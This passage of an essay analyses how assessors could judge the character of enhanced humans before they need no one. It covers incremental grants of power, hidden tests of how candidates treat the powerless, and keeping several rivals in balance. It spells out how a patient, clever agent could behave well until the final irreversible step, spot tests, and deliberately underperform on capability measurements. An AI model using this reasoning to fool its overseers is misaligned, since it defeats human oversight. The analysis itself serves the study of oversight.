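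He does best by giving away *w* ÷ (1 + *w*) of the total. With a weight of 1% he gives away just under 1%, however rich he is, and with a weight of zero he gives nothing. Someone who enjoys other people's misery would pay to cause it.

### An enhanced researcher with colleagues

The enhanced humans Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind would need salaries, laboratories, computers and teammates, and an employer could dismiss them. Most of the evidence about rulers whose power is checked therefore applies to them fairly directly. Brazilian mayors stole less when they could run for re-election, and a researcher who hopes to keep his job has a similar reason to behave. His good conduct would be evidence that he will keep behaving well in that job, but weak evidence of how he would behave without it.

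Studies of mayors do not show how well the checks would work against somebody much cleverer than the people running them. Suppose a researcher could gain 10 by misusing the project's computers and would lose 100 if his managers caught him. He is better off behaving if the chance of being caught is more than one in ten. Managers who catch half of all ordinary cheats might catch only one in twenty cheats as clever as he is. At that rate he would gain on average by cheating, even though he needs his job as much as anyone else does.

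The project could also end the researcher's dependence on others all at once. A team that built an obedient superintelligence might never need an employer again, and whoever controlled it might never need the rest of the team. His colleagues and employers would be in the position of Myerson's captains, and would have to settle who would control the superintelligence before they finished building it.

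### A group that needs only its own members

Suppose a few hundred enhanced people, with machines or land of their own, can do without everyone else but not without one another. Boehm's hunter-gatherers suggest they might treat each other well, since people of similar strength can gang up on a bully. Myerson's court suggests their leader would keep his promises to them.

Neither protects outsiders. The Māori who enslaved the Moriori had strict obligations to their own kin, and members of the enhanced group could be loyal, generous and fair to one another for the same reasons. An observer living among them might see only kindness. Outsiders would be close to the position of Hume's creatures, whose resentment nobody had to fear.

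Studies of economic growth under autocrats are of little use for judging a group that needed no one else, because even a selfish autocrat had some reason to keep part of the population healthy and at work, and the group would have no such reason.

Its members might still restrain one another out of conscience, but Benson-Tilsen's worry about a close community matters a lot here. If 20 members vote on whether to do something terrible, and each has an independent 10% chance of supporting it, the chance of a majority is less than one in a million. But if they have the same teachers and friends, and a bad argument persuades them all in one case out of 20, the chance is at least 5%, and having 20 people vote makes almost no difference.

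### A single mind that needs no one

Genetics alone could not produce a person who needed nobody. An enhanced person would still have to eat and sleep, and would still fall ill and grow old. To do without other people, he would need machines to feed, heal and defend him, and other machines to maintain those. Such a person is the extreme case that the rest of the evidence points towards, but Yudkowsky and Soares propose nothing like this, and say their researchers would not have to become vast superintelligences.

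Hardly anything known about elections, coalitions or courts of captains applies to an enhanced human who would need no one, because all of it concerns people with something to lose. Fear would also largely disappear as a motive. The most relevant remaining evidence is about conduct that nobody could punish, such as private dice rolls, anonymous gifts, the treatment of animals, and the decisions of the few rulers who gave up power they could have kept. This evidence supports a mixed forecast. Many people hold back from stealing and lying when they are alone, fewer share much with strangers, and most treat pigs badly.

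Even the evidence from experiments and diplomatic postings comes from people who needed others in the rest of their lives. A student who leaves money for a stranger in an experiment has spent his life among people who would think less of him if he were a thief, and he returns to them an hour later. An enhanced human who needed no one could go for centuries without having to take an unwelcome opinion seriously. Habits that last through an experiment or a diplomatic posting might not last that long. Some people keep their principles through years of isolation, so the habits might last, but nobody has tested them over centuries.

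An enhanced human who needed no one would be the first person whose character, in the strict sense, others could observe directly, but by then they could do nothing about the result.

### Removing checks a little at a time

Anyone assessing an enhanced person would do better to learn something about him before he no longer needs anyone. They could reduce his dependence on others in small, reversible steps. He might first get a budget that nobody approves in advance, then staff he can hire himself, then a laboratory with fewer inspections. After each step, the assessors would wait, look for changes in his conduct, and restore the check if they found any.

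This would catch impulsive people and has a good chance of catching people whom power changes gradually. In Bendahan and colleagues' second experiment, two increases in power were enough to make some leaders act differently from others who had agreed with them beforehand.

Granting power in steps would be much worse at catching somebody patient. Suppose a candidate can gain 10 by cheating at any step, and completing all the steps brings unchecked power, which he values at 1,000. If the assessors would catch him one time in five, cheating would lose him 200 on average, so he behaves. The assessors therefore learn little more about him from twenty steps than from one. He loses his reason to behave only at the last step, which nobody can reverse.

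Assessors can learn more from the test if they don't promise the candidate greater powers at the end. A candidate who expects his powers to stay limited has less reason to behave well just to gain more. But a clever one may guess that people who trust him will eventually offer more, and he could encourage them to. The assessors can reverse the steps only while they can still see what he is doing and agree among themselves to stop it.

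The people judging the candidate could also ask him to hand back some power, as Christiano expected he would. Returning it is the strongest evidence of his character when he could safely have kept it. A selfish candidate will return it just as readily if he knows that they would take it anyway, or that giving up a small budget will earn him a larger one.

### Watching how he treats the powerless

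Assessors could also look at how the candidate treats those who can't help or harm him, such as patients with dementia, prisoners, junior staff who are about to leave, strangers in countries he will never visit, and animals. If his moral motives apply only to those who might be useful or dangerous to him, he is likely to treat these others worse.

Assessing him is difficult because the assessors themselves can reward him. He may be gentle with a patient because he knows the assessors are reading the notes. There is some evidence, though thin, that powerful people help more when others can see them, which supports this concern. A hidden test avoids the problem only if he doesn't realise he is being tested.

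Suppose a good candidate treats the powerless person well 95% of the time. A selfish candidate always does so when he spots the test, but only 30% of the time when he doesn't. The assessors start out thinking a candidate is equally likely to be good or selfish.

| Chance that a selfish candidate spots the test | Chance that he behaves well | Chance that a candidate who behaved well is good |
|---|---|---|
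| 20% | 44% | 68% |
| 50% | 65% | 59% |
| 80% | 86% | 52% |

The candidate's intelligence would help him recognize a test of his character. It would therefore make sense to collect most of the evidence from years before the enhancement, when he had no idea that anyone would ever study him. But that record would describe somebody with less power and perhaps a different mind.

A failed test can also mislead. Most people eat meat from animals that lived badly, so excluding everyone who does would rule out many people who would never hurt a human being. And someone who is tender with a patient in front of him may prefer not to know how his choices affect people he never sees, like many of the students in Dana and colleagues' experiment. An assessor should want to know whether the candidate looks for such information when nobody makes him.

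### Keeping several of comparable power

The remaining method is to ensure that there is always more than one enhanced person. Several people of similar ability could understand one another's work and catch lies that would fool everybody else. Madison's scheme also needed rivals of comparable strength. This method is the most useful of the three because it doesn't require the assessors to be right about any one candidate.

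Enhancing several people so that they balance one another is nearly worthless as a test of character, because each would again depend on others and so have reason to behave well whatever their character. Ten peaceful years would show that the balance worked, but not what any of them would do if the others died.

The balance could fail in two opposite ways. The members might combine, since they would have more in common with each other than with anyone else, and everyone else would then face a group that needed no outsiders. Choosing members from different countries, with different teachers and employers, and keeping them from forming a single institution might help prevent this. The members might instead distrust one another so much that each raced to get ahead. Fear of rivals has made rulers crueller before, and a fight between the members would hurt bystanders even if nobody won.

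Members who start with equal ability may not stay equal. A small lead might grow if the person who held it could use it to improve himself or his machines, and the others would need to notice in time. So the assessors would have to keep measuring what each member could do alone, including with any machines he controlled, although a member who wanted to get ahead would have good reason to do badly on purpose.
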